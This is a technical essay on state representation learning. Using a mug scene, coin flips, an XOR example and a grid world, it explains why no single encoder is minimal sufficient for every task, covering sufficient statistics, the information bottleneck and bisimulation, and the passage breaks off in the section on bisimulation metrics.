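# Why no single state representation has the right invariances for every task

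## What it means for a representation to have the right invariances

In machine learning, a representation is a version of raw data that later computation can use more easily. For example, a neural network might turn millions of pixel values from a robot's camera into a few hundred numbers, which a smaller program uses to answer a question or pick a movement. The numbers usually leave something out. If two images differ only in what the numbers leave out, the smaller program receives the same input for both, and the representation is invariant to that difference. This invariance can help or hurt, depending on the task. In *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Echchahed and Castro (2025) give the example of a self-driving car, which needs the positions of other vehicles but not the colour of the buildings. A machine that surveys façades for repainting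 does need the colour of the buildings.

A state is a full description of an agent's situation, or an observation, such as a camera image, that stands for it. An encoder is a function φ that maps each state s to a code φ(s), and the representation is the encoder's output. An encoder merges two states when it gives them the same code, so anything computed from the code is the same for both. A representation is invariant to a feature of the state if the code stays the same when that feature changes. A task is either a question about the state or a reward function to maximise, and a readout is the task-specific function that turns a code into an answer, a value or an action.

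The standard model for reward tasks is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a) for taking that action. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The agent seeks a policy that maximises the expected value of the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. If the policy takes an encoder's output φ(s) as input instead of s, it must give the same action probabilities in any two states that the encoder maps to the same representation.

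### One mug, three questions

Suppose a room contains one mug and has one picture on the wall. The mug is red, blue, green or white. It is on the shelf, the table, the floor or the windowsill, and it is either upright or tipped over. The picture is one of eight. That makes 4 × 4 × 2 × 8 = 256 states. If all are equally likely, a full description takes 8 bits: two for colour, two for location, one for orientation and three for the picture.

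Each question about the room sorts the 256 states into groups whose members share an answer. Soatto and Chiuso (2014), in *Visual Representations*, treat visual tasks the same way, as questions about a scene that divide the possible scenes into classes.

| Question | Groups | States per group | Changes that leave the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mug on the shelf? | 2 | 64 and 192 | colour, orientation, picture, any move between table, floor and windowsill |
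| Which colour is the mug? | 4 | 64 each | location, orientation, picture |
| Is the mug upright? | 2 | 128 each | colour, location, picture |

A representation is sufficient for a task if it keeps every distinction the task needs, so that some readout can get the answer from the code in every state. It is minimal sufficient if it also keeps no other distinctions. For a question h, an encoder φ has the right invariances if it is minimal sufficient, meaning that φ(s) = φ(s′) exactly when h(s) = h(s′). Both directions of this condition matter. Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015) point out in *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* that a constant function is trivially invariant, so they also require selectivity, meaning that two inputs may share a code only if one is a permitted transformation of the other.

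A feature that changes the observation but carries no information about the task is a nuisance. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017), Achille and Soatto proved that, among all sufficient representations, the minimal ones are exactly those that nuisances affect least. But which features are nuisances differs between rows of the table. Repainting the mug doesn't change the answer to the shelf question, but a representation for the colour question has to register it. Moving the mug from the shelf to the table changes the shelf answer but not the colour answer. The wall picture is the only feature that is a nuisance for all three questions. In *Geometric Factorization of Sufficient Harmonic Representations*, Stewart (2026) states the general point that minimality is a property of a representation relative to a task, not of the representation alone.

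The shelf question also shows why it is safer to talk about merged states than about features. The best encoder for that question merges table, floor and windowsill but keeps the shelf separate, so it is neither invariant to location nor fully sensitive to it.

Grouping states by reward alone can discard information needed to choose an action. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 whenever the mug is on the shelf, and 0 otherwise. The reward splits the states into the same two groups as the shelf question, but to fetch the mug, the robot must also distinguish a mug on the table from one on the floor. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small formal example of the same problem, in which an encoder merges two states that lead to different successors. What follows the merged code then depends on the history, and no Markov decision process over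 the codes is faithful to the original. The usual remedy is bisimulation, a stricter grouping that merges states only if, under every action, they have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group.

### Too much invariance and too little

An encoder is over-invariant for a task if it merges states that the task must distinguish, and under-invariant if it distinguishes states that the task treats alike.

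The two-code encoder that is ideal for the shelf question is over-invariant when the task is to report the mug's colour. Whichever code it produces, all four colours remain equally likely, so the best possible readout is right a quarter of the time, the same as guessing without looking at the room. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, give the general formula for the lowest achievable error, which is the average, over codes, of one minus the probability of the most likely answer given the code. Here that is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, and no amount of training data lowers it.

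An encoder that assigns 256 unrelated codes, one per state, is under-invariant for the task of telling whether the mug is on the shelf. The codes retain all the information, but a readout that learns the answer code by code from 100 different labelled states has no basis for answering on the other 156. With the minimal encoder, two labelled states, one from each group, are enough. A worse risk is that the readout learns to rely on an irrelevant feature. If the same harbour scene hung on the wall in every training image with the mug on the shelf, a readout could learn to use the picture, and it would fail once somebody replaced the picture.

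Anselmi and colleagues calculate that a linear learner needs (p/k)² times fewer examples if the representation is already invariant to an object's position, where the object fills a k × k pixel window somewhere in a p × p pixel image. For a 10 × 10 pixel object in a 100 × 100 pixel image, that is 100 times fewer examples.

Over-invariance is therefore the worse fault, because it makes the answer impossible to recover, while under-invariance means the learner needs more examples and may learn wrong shortcuts. Echchahed and Castro describe the same asymmetry in reinforcement learning, where surplus information slows learning but missing information prevents the agent from reaching the best policy. An encoder can also have both faults for the same task. For the colour question, an encoder that records only location and wall picture is over-invariant because it merges the colours, and under-invariant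 because it separates states by details unrelated to colour.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues argued as early as 2018, in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, that image classifiers are both too sensitive to irrelevant changes and too invariant to relevant ones. They defined relevance by an oracle, such as a human judge. A change to an image is semantic if it changes the oracle's answer and a nuisance if it doesn't. To expose the excess invariance, they trained an invertible network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier used only 1,000 of the network's output numbers. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but produced exactly the class scores of the first. The network's error rate on ordinary test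 images was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of a conventional network, so the usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem.

Soatto and Chiuso argue that invariance does not always reduce discriminating power. They give the example of averaging an image over all rotations about its centre, which leaves only concentric circles. Nobody can reconstruct the original from the circles, but they may still be enough for a classification task. An encoder for a single task can therefore be fully invariant to nuisances and lose nothing the task needs, but different tasks can require conflicting invariances.

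### Merging, distance and readout

People use the word "invariant" loosely for three different facts about an encoder: which states it maps to the same code, how far apart it places the codes of the remaining states, and what a readout can recover from those codes. These facts don't always go together, and much confusion about pretrained models comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about another.

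If the red mug and the blue mug have the same code, the difference between them cannot be recovered from it, because any function of the code gives the same output for both, however large or well trained the function is. The information-theoretic version of this is the data processing inequality. According to *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), it means that information cannot increase along a causal chain.

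Distance is a different matter, as a small construction by Lin (2025), in *Perceptual Reality Transformer*, makes clear. Lin had sentences in mind, but the mug will do. Let the code of a state be (u, ±ε), where u is a vector of length 1 for the wall picture and the last number is +ε for an upright mug and −ε for a tipped one. Start from an upright mug with a harbour on the wall. Compare it with an upright mug beside a portrait, and with a tipped mug beside the same harbour. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two codes, ranks the candidates by the sign of

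(ρ − 1 + 2ε²) / (1 + ε²),

where ρ is the similarity of the two picture vectors. Whenever 2ε² < 1 − ρ, the tipped mug comes out as the closer match. With ρ = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, the similarities are 0.83 for the tipped mug and 0.54 for the upright one. Yet the encoder has merged nothing: the sign of the last number gives the orientation without error, and a readout that looks only at that number answers the question perfectly.

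Something close to this happens in CLIP, OpenAI's widely used pair of encoders that place images and captions in one space. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested whether CLIP can tell "red cube and blue sphere" from "blue cube and red sphere". On rendered scenes of simple shapes, CLIP chose the right caption by cosine similarity with an accuracy of 0.58, where chance is 0.50. Yet its image codes do keep the two arrangements distinct, since a linear classifier could read the colour of a given object from the unchanged codes with an accuracy of 0.96, where chance is 0.12. Koishigarina and colleagues then trained a single linear layer on top of the caption codes, without changing either encoder, and raised the matching accuracy to 0.95. The adjusted system did slightly worse at classifying single objects.

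How much information can be recovered from a representation depends on the readout. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of an encrypted message, which carries as much Shannon information as the plain text but is almost useless to a reader with limited computing power. They therefore measure information relative to a family of permitted predictors, and by that measure decryption creates usable information. Meng and colleagues produced a comparable effect by scrambling the codes of a frozen encoder with reversible transformations, then measuring how useful the results were for new tasks. Applying the same transformation to all samples made almost no difference (a score of 0.4099, against 0.4096 before), but applying a separate one to each sample lowered the score to 0.0154. Undoing the transformations restored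 it to 0.4096.

A trained readout does not always fix the problem, however. *Axis-LoRA* (2026) examined text encoders for retrieving personal memories, including cases that depend on when something happened. On those time-based cases, adding a trained two-layer network on top of the frozen codes raised the share of searches with the right memory in the top ten by 8.9 to 14.4 percentage points across three encoders. Most of the gap remained, and the extra network did not consistently help with other kinds of distinction. A code can preserve a distinction too weakly for a practical readout to use. Systems that compare codes directly by distance have no trained readout to correct the weighting.

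### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that no single state representation has the right invariances for every task can mean at least three things, which need very different kinds of support.

The weakest form of the claim is that no representation is minimal sufficient for two tasks with different groupings. This follows from the definitions, because an encoder has only one grouping and a minimal sufficient encoder has exactly the grouping of its task. The limit does little harm on its own. An encoder that records the mug's colour and location has all the information needed to answer both the colour question and the shelf question perfectly, though it keeps more distinctions than either question requires.

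A stronger form of the claim is that any representation that merges two different states fails some conceivable task, namely telling which of the two is the actual one. An encoder can avoid this only by merging nothing, and in the mug scene such an encoder just renumbers the 256 states. This claim is also beyond dispute, but the task an encoder fails may be one that nobody would ever set.

The claim that no single state representation has the right invariances for every task has practical consequences only if the failures matter for tasks people actually set, and no definition can settle whether they do. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023), a thesis, warns that a representation sufficient for every training task may still omit what a later task needs, and recommends aiming for whatever tasks "might be reasonably expected". How useful that recommendation is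 depends on how predictable the tasks are.

Meng and colleagues offer some early evidence for this worry. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, they compared nine pairs of encoders whose performance on the original task differed by 0.0036 on average. On new tasks with few labelled examples, the encoders trained to preserve an additional set of distinctions scored 0.1718 higher. On a dataset of simple rendered shapes, the same kind of extra training made the encoders slightly worse at new tasks (0.6040 against 0.6410), although every encoder had a perfect score on the original task. Which encoder was better depended on the new tasks, and performance on the original task was not enough to tell which it would be. But the networks and images were small, and the experimenters chose the new tasks, so the results do not show how often large general-purpose encoders fail in this way.

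## Sufficient statistics and the information bottleneck

The questions about the mug have a definite answer in every state, but data often provide only partial evidence for an answer. Ten flips of a coin, for example, give some evidence of its bias but don't determine it. In the 1920s, statisticians defined what it means to keep everything relevant in such cases, and information theorists later turned the idea into an objective that a learning system can optimise. To apply either theory, someone must first choose the quantity of interest.

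### What a statistic may leave out

In *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, Fisher (1922) described the purpose of statistical methods as "the reduction of data". He wanted to replace data too large to take in with a few numbers that keep as much of the relevant information as possible, ideally all of it. A statistic is any function of the data, so it is an encoder, and the data are the state. The task is to estimate a parameter, an unknown number in the model that generated the data.

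In Fisher's definition, a statistic is sufficient for a parameter if no other statistic from the same sample adds information about the parameter's value. In the modern definition, which is easier to check, a statistic T is sufficient for a parameter θ if the distribution of the data given T does not depend on θ. Once T is known, the rest of the data gives no further information about θ.

An insufficient statistic wastes data. Fisher compares two estimates of the spread of a normal (bell-shaped) population, one based on the average absolute deviation and the other on the average squared deviation. Both give the right value when applied to the whole population. In a finite sample, the squared deviations contain all the information about the spread, and estimating it from the absolute deviations takes 14% more observations for the same precision.

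A sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic, so any further merging would lose relevant information. Around 1950 the statisticians Erich Lehmann and Henry Scheffé showed how to find one. A minimal sufficient statistic gives two data sets x and x′ the same value exactly when the ratio f(x; θ)/f(x′; θ) is the same for every θ, where f(x; θ) is the probability of the data x when the parameter is θ. This is the earlier condition for the right invariances, except that two states now count as alike if they support the same conclusions about θ.

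### Ten flips of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability p, and someone flips it ten times. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences. If the flips are independent, a sequence with k heads has probability

pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

which depends on the sequence only through k. Given that k = 7, for instance, each of the 120 sequences with seven heads has probability 1/120, whatever p is. So the number of heads is sufficient for p. It is also minimal, because the ratio of the probabilities of two sequences with k and k′ heads is (p/(1 − p)) to the power k − k′, and that is free of p only if k = k′. An encoder that outputs the number of heads replaces 1,024 states with 11 codes and loses nothing about the bias.

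The count of heads is less useful for determining whether the last flip was heads. Given k heads in ten flips, the probability that the last was heads is k/10, so a count of five leaves even odds. If the coin is fair, the best guess from the count is right 62% of the time, against 50% for a guess without any data. A one-bit code that records the last flip is right every time, but it is a poor substitute for the count when estimating the bias because it discards the other nine flips.

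The count of heads also fails when the question is whether the flips are independent. Suppose the alternative is a sticky coin, whose first flip is fair and whose later flips each repeat the previous one with probability r. A sequence of ten flips with c changes between neighbouring flips then has probability ½ · r⁹⁻ᶜ(1 − r)ᶜ. The minimal sufficient statistic for r is therefore the number of changes, and the flips are independent when r = ½. The sequences HHHHHTTTTT and HTHTHTHTHT both contain five heads, so the count can't distinguish them. Independent fair flips produce them equally often, but a sticky coin with r = 0.9 produces the first 9⁸ (about 43 million) times as often as the second. The number of changes is zero for both ten heads and ten tails, so it can't distinguish those two sequences when the question is the coin's bias.

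Fisher separated choosing a model from estimating its parameters, and he wanted statisticians to test the chosen model against the data afterwards. Reducing the data too early makes that test impossible. For example, the order of coin flips is irrelevant to the coin's bias only if the flips are independent, and someone who has kept only the number of heads can no longer check whether they were.

### One quantity, every decision

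Estimates usually serve decisions, and David Blackwell showed that a sufficient statistic preserves the information needed for both. A decision problem consists of an unknown quantity θ, a set of actions, and a loss for each action under each value of θ. An experiment is any procedure that yields data whose distribution depends on θ. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) starts from a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, for every choice of losses, every level of risk (expected loss) attainable with the second is also attainable with the first.

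Under Blackwell's own criterion, as described in *Comparison of Sequential Experiments*, the first experiment is sufficient for the second if someone who has observed the first can reproduce the distribution of the second by randomising, without knowing θ. This criterion doesn't involve losses, but it always agrees with the rule based on them. Sherman and Stein had shown this for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

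Half of the theorem is easy to prove with the coin. Suppose Ann has the full record of the ten flips and Ben knows only the number of heads, which is seven. Ben writes seven H's and three T's on slips of paper and draws them in random order. His simulated record has the same distribution as Ann's real one for every value of p, because all 120 orders are equally likely given the count. Ben can apply any rule Ann uses to choose an action from her record to his own, and his expected loss will equal hers for every p. The same argument works for any sufficient statistic, so replacing the full data with a sufficient statistic for θ doesn't increase the achievable expected loss in any decision problem about θ.

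The count of heads looks like a universal representation, and an opponent of the no-single-representation claim could fairly cite it. It serves someone betting on the next flip, someone deciding whether to replace the coin, and someone forecasting the next thousand flips, and nobody has to know their loss functions in advance. If every task in a family depends on the data only through one quantity θ, then one compact representation can serve the whole family without loss.

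But in "any decision problem about θ", the loss depends only on θ and the chosen action. Ben's forged sequence ends in heads with probability 7/10 whether or not the real one did, so he does worse than Ann if the loss depends on the real last flip. The count is universal only after someone chooses the bias as the quantity of interest.

Fisher noticed in 1922 that what is relevant depends on which parameters an investigator wants to know. A population of two correlated normal measurements takes five numbers to describe (two means, two standard deviations and the correlation), but an investigator often wants only the correlation. His other example is a table of recoveries from smallpox among vaccinated and unvaccinated patients. One school of statisticians treated the proportion of vaccinated patients as relevant, while others dismissed it as irrelevant.

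Setting θ to the entire state doesn't produce a universal representation either, because an encoder is then sufficient only if it merges no states, which leaves it with no invariances. Blackwell's ordering also leaves many encoders unranked. For the mug, a code for colour is better than a code for location in some decision problems and worse in others.

### Measuring relevance in bits

Exact sufficiency is all or nothing. To trade a little relevance for a lot of compression, one needs a measure of each. The entropy of a random variable X, in bits, is

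H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which is 1 for a fair coin flip and 8 for the mug scene. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, after someone learns X. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent.

From here on, X is the state, Z is the code and Y is the answer to the task. The encoder computes Z from X alone, possibly with some randomness, so by the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). The code is sufficient for Y when I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y).

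Suppose all biases of the coin between 0 and 1 are equally likely beforehand. The full sequence then has 8.45 bits of entropy, 1.23 of which are information about the bias. The count of heads has only 3.46 bits of entropy but the same 1.23 bits of information about the bias. The encoder therefore removes almost 5 bits without losing any information about the bias.

A minimal sufficient statistic exists under mild conditions, but it may hardly compress the data. Broadly, its size stays fixed as the data accumulate only in the exponential families, a class of models that includes the coin and the bell curve. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in self-supervised learning, is therefore a little loose when it motivates the bottleneck by claiming that most distributions lack exact minimal sufficient statistics.

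### The bottleneck

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, approached the problem from lossy compression. The standard theory, called rate distortion theory, finds the fewest bits that keep the average distortion below a limit. It requires a distortion function, which assigns a penalty to each way of misrepresenting the data, and somebody has to supply that function first. Tishby and colleagues objected that an arbitrary choice of distortion function is an arbitrary choice of features. They asked instead for a second variable Y that determines what is relevant, and looked for the encoder that minimises

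I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term is the number of bits the code retains about the state, and the second is the number it retains about Y, weighted by β. At β = 0 the best code sends every state to a single point. As β grows, finer codes become worthwhile.

This objective depends on the task only through Y. Tishby and colleagues illustrate the choice of Y with recorded speech. For the same sound X, Y might be the transcript for one purpose and the speaker's identity for another. An encoder for transcripts should discard most of the differences between voices, while an encoder for identifying speakers should keep them.

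The same reversal is easy to calculate for the mug. With β = 2, the objective has the following values, where lower is better:

| Code | Bits about the state | Objective if Y is colour | Objective if Y is location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Location | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Colour and location | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Full state | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The best code for the colour question scores worse on the location question than a constant code, which conveys no information. The code that answers both questions perfectly scores no better than the constant on either one, because the objective penalizes bits that Y doesn't require. A designer can put both answers into Y, and then the four-bit code scores best, at −4, but this requires knowing both questions beforehand.

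Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best encoder. It assigns state x to code z with probability proportional to

p(z) · exp(−β D),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of Y given x and the distribution of Y given z, a measure of how badly the second stands in for the first. So the method groups states by what they predict about Y, and two states that look completely different belong together if they predict the same answers. The formula is circular, because the distribution of Y given z depends on the encoder itself, and Tishby and colleagues solve it by repeated updating.

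When the state determines the answer, as it does for the mug, any β above 1 makes the minimal sufficient code optimal. When the answer remains uncertain given the state, the trade-off is gradual. If one state gives a 50% chance of success and another gives 52%, a moderate β mostly merges them, which shortens the code but makes it slightly over-invariant.

Blackwell's guarantee for exact sufficiency does not extend to a code that is only nearly sufficient, so it can't be used to judge how much that over-invariance matters. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), a survey, notes that the use of mutual information seems to have been motivated by intuition about relevance rather than by a well-posed coding problem. Researchers later connected it to logarithmic loss, which penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Bits are the right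 unit for that loss but can be badly misleading for others. Suppose Y for a driving system records which of two equally common lanes the car is in and, independently, whether a pedestrian is ahead, which happens in one image in a thousand. The lane accounts for 1 bit and the pedestrian for about 0.011 bits, so an encoder could keep about 99% of the information about Y and ignore every pedestrian.

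Some researchers have also proposed that the bottleneck explains how deep networks learn, with each layer compressing the one before, but this is disputed. *Neural spikes as rare events* (2023) cites work by Saxe and colleagues, who argued that the supporting results were specific to one experimental set-up. The dispute is about what ordinary training does, so it doesn't affect the bottleneck objective or the results that follow from it.

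### Why removing surplus information forces invariance

*Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* gives a short, complete proof of the link between minimality and invariance. Let N be a nuisance, meaning that I(Y;N) = 0, and let Z be a sufficient code, which depends on Y and N only through X.

1. An encoder cannot add information, so I(Z; Y, N) ≤ I(Z;X).
2. The chain rule for mutual information splits the left side into I(Z;N) + I(Z;Y|N), where the second term is the information Z gives about Y to someone who already knows N. Therefore I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y|N).
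3. Because Y and N are independent, learning N alone leaves the uncertainty about Y at H(Y). So I(Z;Y|N) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z,N). Learning N in addition to Z can only reduce the uncertainty about Y, so this is at least H(Y) − H(Y|Z), which is I(Z;Y).
4. Because Z is sufficient, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y).

Together these give the bound

I(Z;N) ≤ I(Z;X) − I(X;Y).

The right side is the surplus, or the information in the code beyond what the state provides about the answer. For the colour question, if the code is the full state of the mug scene, the surplus is 8 − 2 = 6 bits, all about location, orientation and the wall picture. If the encoder drops the picture, the surplus falls to 3 bits. If it drops everything except colour, the surplus is zero and the code is independent of every nuisance, including any that the designer never thought of. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*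 (2017) concludes that reducing information while preserving sufficiency can produce invariance, and that this is often easier than imposing it by hand.

Achille and Soatto also proved that the bound is nearly tight. If the answers come from a discrete set, one can always write the state as a function of the answer and some independent nuisance. For that nuisance, the bound falls short of equality by at most H(Y|X), which is zero when the state determines the answer. In those cases, all surplus information is about some nuisance.

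If the state leaves the answer uncertain, even a minimal sufficient code may contain surplus information. The count of heads is a minimal sufficient code for the coin's bias, but only 1.23 of its 3.46 bits of entropy are about the bias. The other 2.23 bits come from the randomness of the flips, and no encoder can remove them without also losing information about the bias. This is why Achille and Soatto claim only that a minimal sufficient code is maximally insensitive to nuisances, meaning as insensitive as any sufficient code can be.

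To illustrate the effect, they trained a network to classify 40 yes/no attributes in CelebA, a collection of face photographs, under a penalty on the information stored in the network's weights. Their theory ties this to the information in its codes. A second network then generated faces from the codes alone. With a weak penalty, the generated face stayed close to the original, including the background. As the penalty grew, the generated face kept the original's hair colour, sex and expression, but the second network made up a new background and hair style. The result fits the theory, although it rests on inspecting pictures rather than measuring how much information was lost. What the encoder discards also depends heavily on the labels, so the same encoder would be a poor choice for cataloguing hair styles.

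Whether something is a nuisance also depends on the data distribution. Suppose the harbour picture from the earlier example appears in every training image with the mug on the shelf, and in no other image. The picture then predicts perfectly whether the mug is on the shelf, so by definition it is not a nuisance. Within that training set, a code for whether the picture is present is identical to a code for whether the mug is on the shelf, so both have the same value under the bottleneck objective.

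Rearranging the bound gives I(Z;X) ≥ I(X;Y) + I(Z;N), so a code that is sufficient for Y and also keeps b bits about N must carry at least b bits more than the state provides about Y. A sufficient code with no surplus keeps nothing about N, but a second task may depend on N. Soatto and Chiuso give the example of viewpoint, which is a nuisance for detecting objects but not for navigation, because a robot has to control its own position relative to its surroundings. An encoder trained to remove all trace of viewpoint is therefore unusable for steering. Choosing the alterations when training an encoder on pairs of altered images involves the same kind of decision about what to discard.

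### Three tasks and two bits

The smallest example of this conflict uses two independent fair bits, A and B, which give four equally likely states. The three tasks are to report A, to report B, and to report A XOR B, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Each answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each task needs exactly one bit.

No one-bit code serves two of the tasks exactly. Any two of the three answers determine the third and also determine the state. A code that yielded two of them would have to distinguish four states, and a one-bit code has only two values. Two bits, A and B themselves, serve all three tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers with the best readout for each code:

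| Code | Entropy | A | B | A XOR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 bit | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| A XOR B | 1 bit | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| A AND B | 0.81 bits | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| A and B separately | 2 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A one-bit encoder that is perfect for one task leaves the other two at chance. The nuisance bound with zero surplus applies here because A, B and A XOR B are pairwise independent, so each is a nuisance for the other two. The AND code separates the state where both bits are 1 from the other three. It is perfect for no task, but it gives 75% accuracy on all three, compared with an average of 67% for a code that is perfect for one.

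The example also shows that testing features one at a time can misidentify nuisances, because two features can each be irrelevant to a task on their own but relevant together. Suppose a sensor delivers the state as two readings, B and A XOR B, and the task is to report A. An engineer who tests each reading separately finds that neither is correlated with A and classifies both as nuisances. But the two readings together determine A, so an encoder that is invariant to both retains no information about the state.

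### When nobody has named the task

The right code depends on the task Y. Soatto and Chiuso conclude that if nothing is known about the task, the only optimal representation is the trivial one that stores all the data, because the task could be to report the value of a particular pixel in a particular image. For the mug scene, this is the encoder that merely renumbers the 256 states.

The conclusion doesn't require total ignorance. It only requires that the tasks together distinguish every pair of states, which matters much more than the number of tasks. Eight yes/no questions, one for each bit of the description, distinguish all 256 mug states, so an encoder that must answer all eight exactly has to store everything. In the example with two fair bits, any two of the three tasks were enough. But if there were a million different questions and none depended on the wall picture, an encoder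 could discard it.

The argument depends more on the word "optimal". Soatto and Chiuso require a representation that loses no performance on the task, and they prefer a simpler one only among those that meet this requirement. Under that standard, one obscure pixel query counts as much as the question that every user asks. A designer with limited memory and some idea of how likely each question is would reason differently. If A, B and A XOR B are equally likely to come up and the code may have only two values, the AND code is the best choice, even though it is lossy for all three. But this designer knows something about the task, while Soatto and Chiuso assume that nothing is known.

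The pixel query also doesn't quite fit their own definition of a task as a question about the scene, because a pixel's value is a fact about the image. The scene corresponds to the coin's bias, and the pixel's value to its last flip. If every permitted task concerns the scene, a sufficient statistic for the scene is enough. By a theorem they cite, the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed image under each possible scene, is a minimal sufficient statistic. Two photographs that differ only in sensor noise can have the same likelihood function, up to a constant factor, and an encoder can then give them the same representation. So not knowing which question about the scene will come up does not by itself require storing every pixel. This saving is hard to achieve in practice, because the ideal representations they construct from the likelihood are generally infinite-dimensional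 and have to be approximated.

Even if an encoder keeps all the data, its designer must still choose which features a readout can recover easily, and that choice is also a guess about future tasks.

Soatto and Chiuso do not recommend the trivial representation. They add that many tasks can share a representation because they share nuisances, such as changes in illumination and occlusions (objects that hide parts of others). But these are not nuisances for every task. Anyone estimating the time of day from a photograph needs the lighting, and a robot that has to reach behind a box needs to register what the box hides. A designer who discards lighting assumes that no task will need it, which is a safe assumption for a system that only has to recognise mugs.

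## State abstraction and bisimulation: how the reward decides which states count as the same

Most of the tasks so far have been questions about a scene or about whatever produced the data, and a code was good enough if a readout could get the answer from it. In this section, the task is a reward function. The agent's actions have delayed effects, as they did for the robot that fetches the mug, so its code must also support predictions about what each action leads to. Reinforcement learning researchers call an encoder for such problems a state abstraction, and much of their work concerns how alike two states must be before an agent can safely merge them.

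### Merged states must agree about what follows

In symbols, a grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same group satisfy, for every action a and every group C,

R(s, a) = R(t, a) and Σ P(s′|s, a) = Σ P(s′|t, a),

where both sums run over the states s′ in C. The condition on transitions compares the chances of reaching each group, not each individual state. Two camera images that differ only in the wall picture can therefore share a group even though they lead to different next images, as long as those next images also share a group.

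Bisimulation comes from the theory of concurrent processes, where it is used to decide whether two processes behave alike. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, brought it to decision problems, and Givan, Dean and Greig developed it further in 2003. The definition uses the groups to define the groups, but Dean and Givan gave an algorithm that avoids this apparent circularity. It starts from any grouping and splits groups until, under each action, all members of a group have the same probability of moving to each other group. It makes no unnecessary splits, so the result is the coarsest grouping with this property. If the initial grouping puts states together exactly when their rewards are equal, the result is the coarsest bisimulation, and an agent can solve the original problem by solving a smaller one whose states are the groups.

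### One grid and several rewards

Suppose a robot stands in one cell of a 3 × 3 grid. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the edge leaves it where it is. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins in the right column and 0 for every other step.

Grouping the cells by reward alone puts the three cells of the right column in one group and the other six in another. The group of six has to split because moving right takes the robot into the right column from the middle column but not from the left. From every cell in a given column, the same action leads to the same column, so the procedure stops with three groups, one for each column. The robot's row doesn't affect any future reward, and the grouping is invariant to it.

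| Reward | Groups | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in the right column | columns | 3 |
| 1 in the top row | rows | 3 |
| both rewards, kept separate | single cells | 9 |
| 1 in the top right corner only | single cells | 9 |
| 0 everywhere | the whole grid | 1 |

The grid, the robot and the actions are the same in every row of the table. When the reward is in the right column, the grouping has to keep the robot's column and can discard its row. Moving the reward to the top row reverses this. A representation for both rewards needs the common refinement of the two groupings, which is the coarsest grouping that keeps every distinction made by either one. Here the common refinement puts each of the nine cells in its own group, so the representation has no invariance left.

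If the grid has no reward, bisimulation puts all the cells in one group, because they all earn the same and every action leads back into the group. This is correct for an agent that will never earn anything, but it is a problem for one that hasn't found the reward yet. If the only reward is in the top right corner, the exact bisimulation separates all nine cells, because each needs a different combination of moves up and right to reach the corner. But until the robot first acts in that corner, its experience is the same as in a grid without reward. An encoder that groups states by the rewards observed so far would therefore merge all the cells and lose the distinctions the robot needs to explore systematically.

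Sparse rewards are difficult because, for a long time, the data don't show which distinctions between states matter. A sparse reward can still require many distinctions. One rewarded cell needs nine groups of states, while three rewarded cells in a column need only three. If somebody specifies the reward only after training, bisimulation can't determine the groups beforehand, which is one reason to train encoders with objectives that use no reward.

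### From a grouping to a distance

Exact bisimulation is also brittle. Suppose a button sends a robot to its charging station with probability 0.50 from one state and 0.51 from another, and the two states are otherwise alike. The definition separates them just as firmly as if the probabilities were 0 and 1. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. Its general form is

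d(s, t) = maxₐ [ c_R |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c_T W(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a)) ],

where c_R and c_T are weights. A common choice, used below, is c_R = 1 and c_T = γ, the discount factor.

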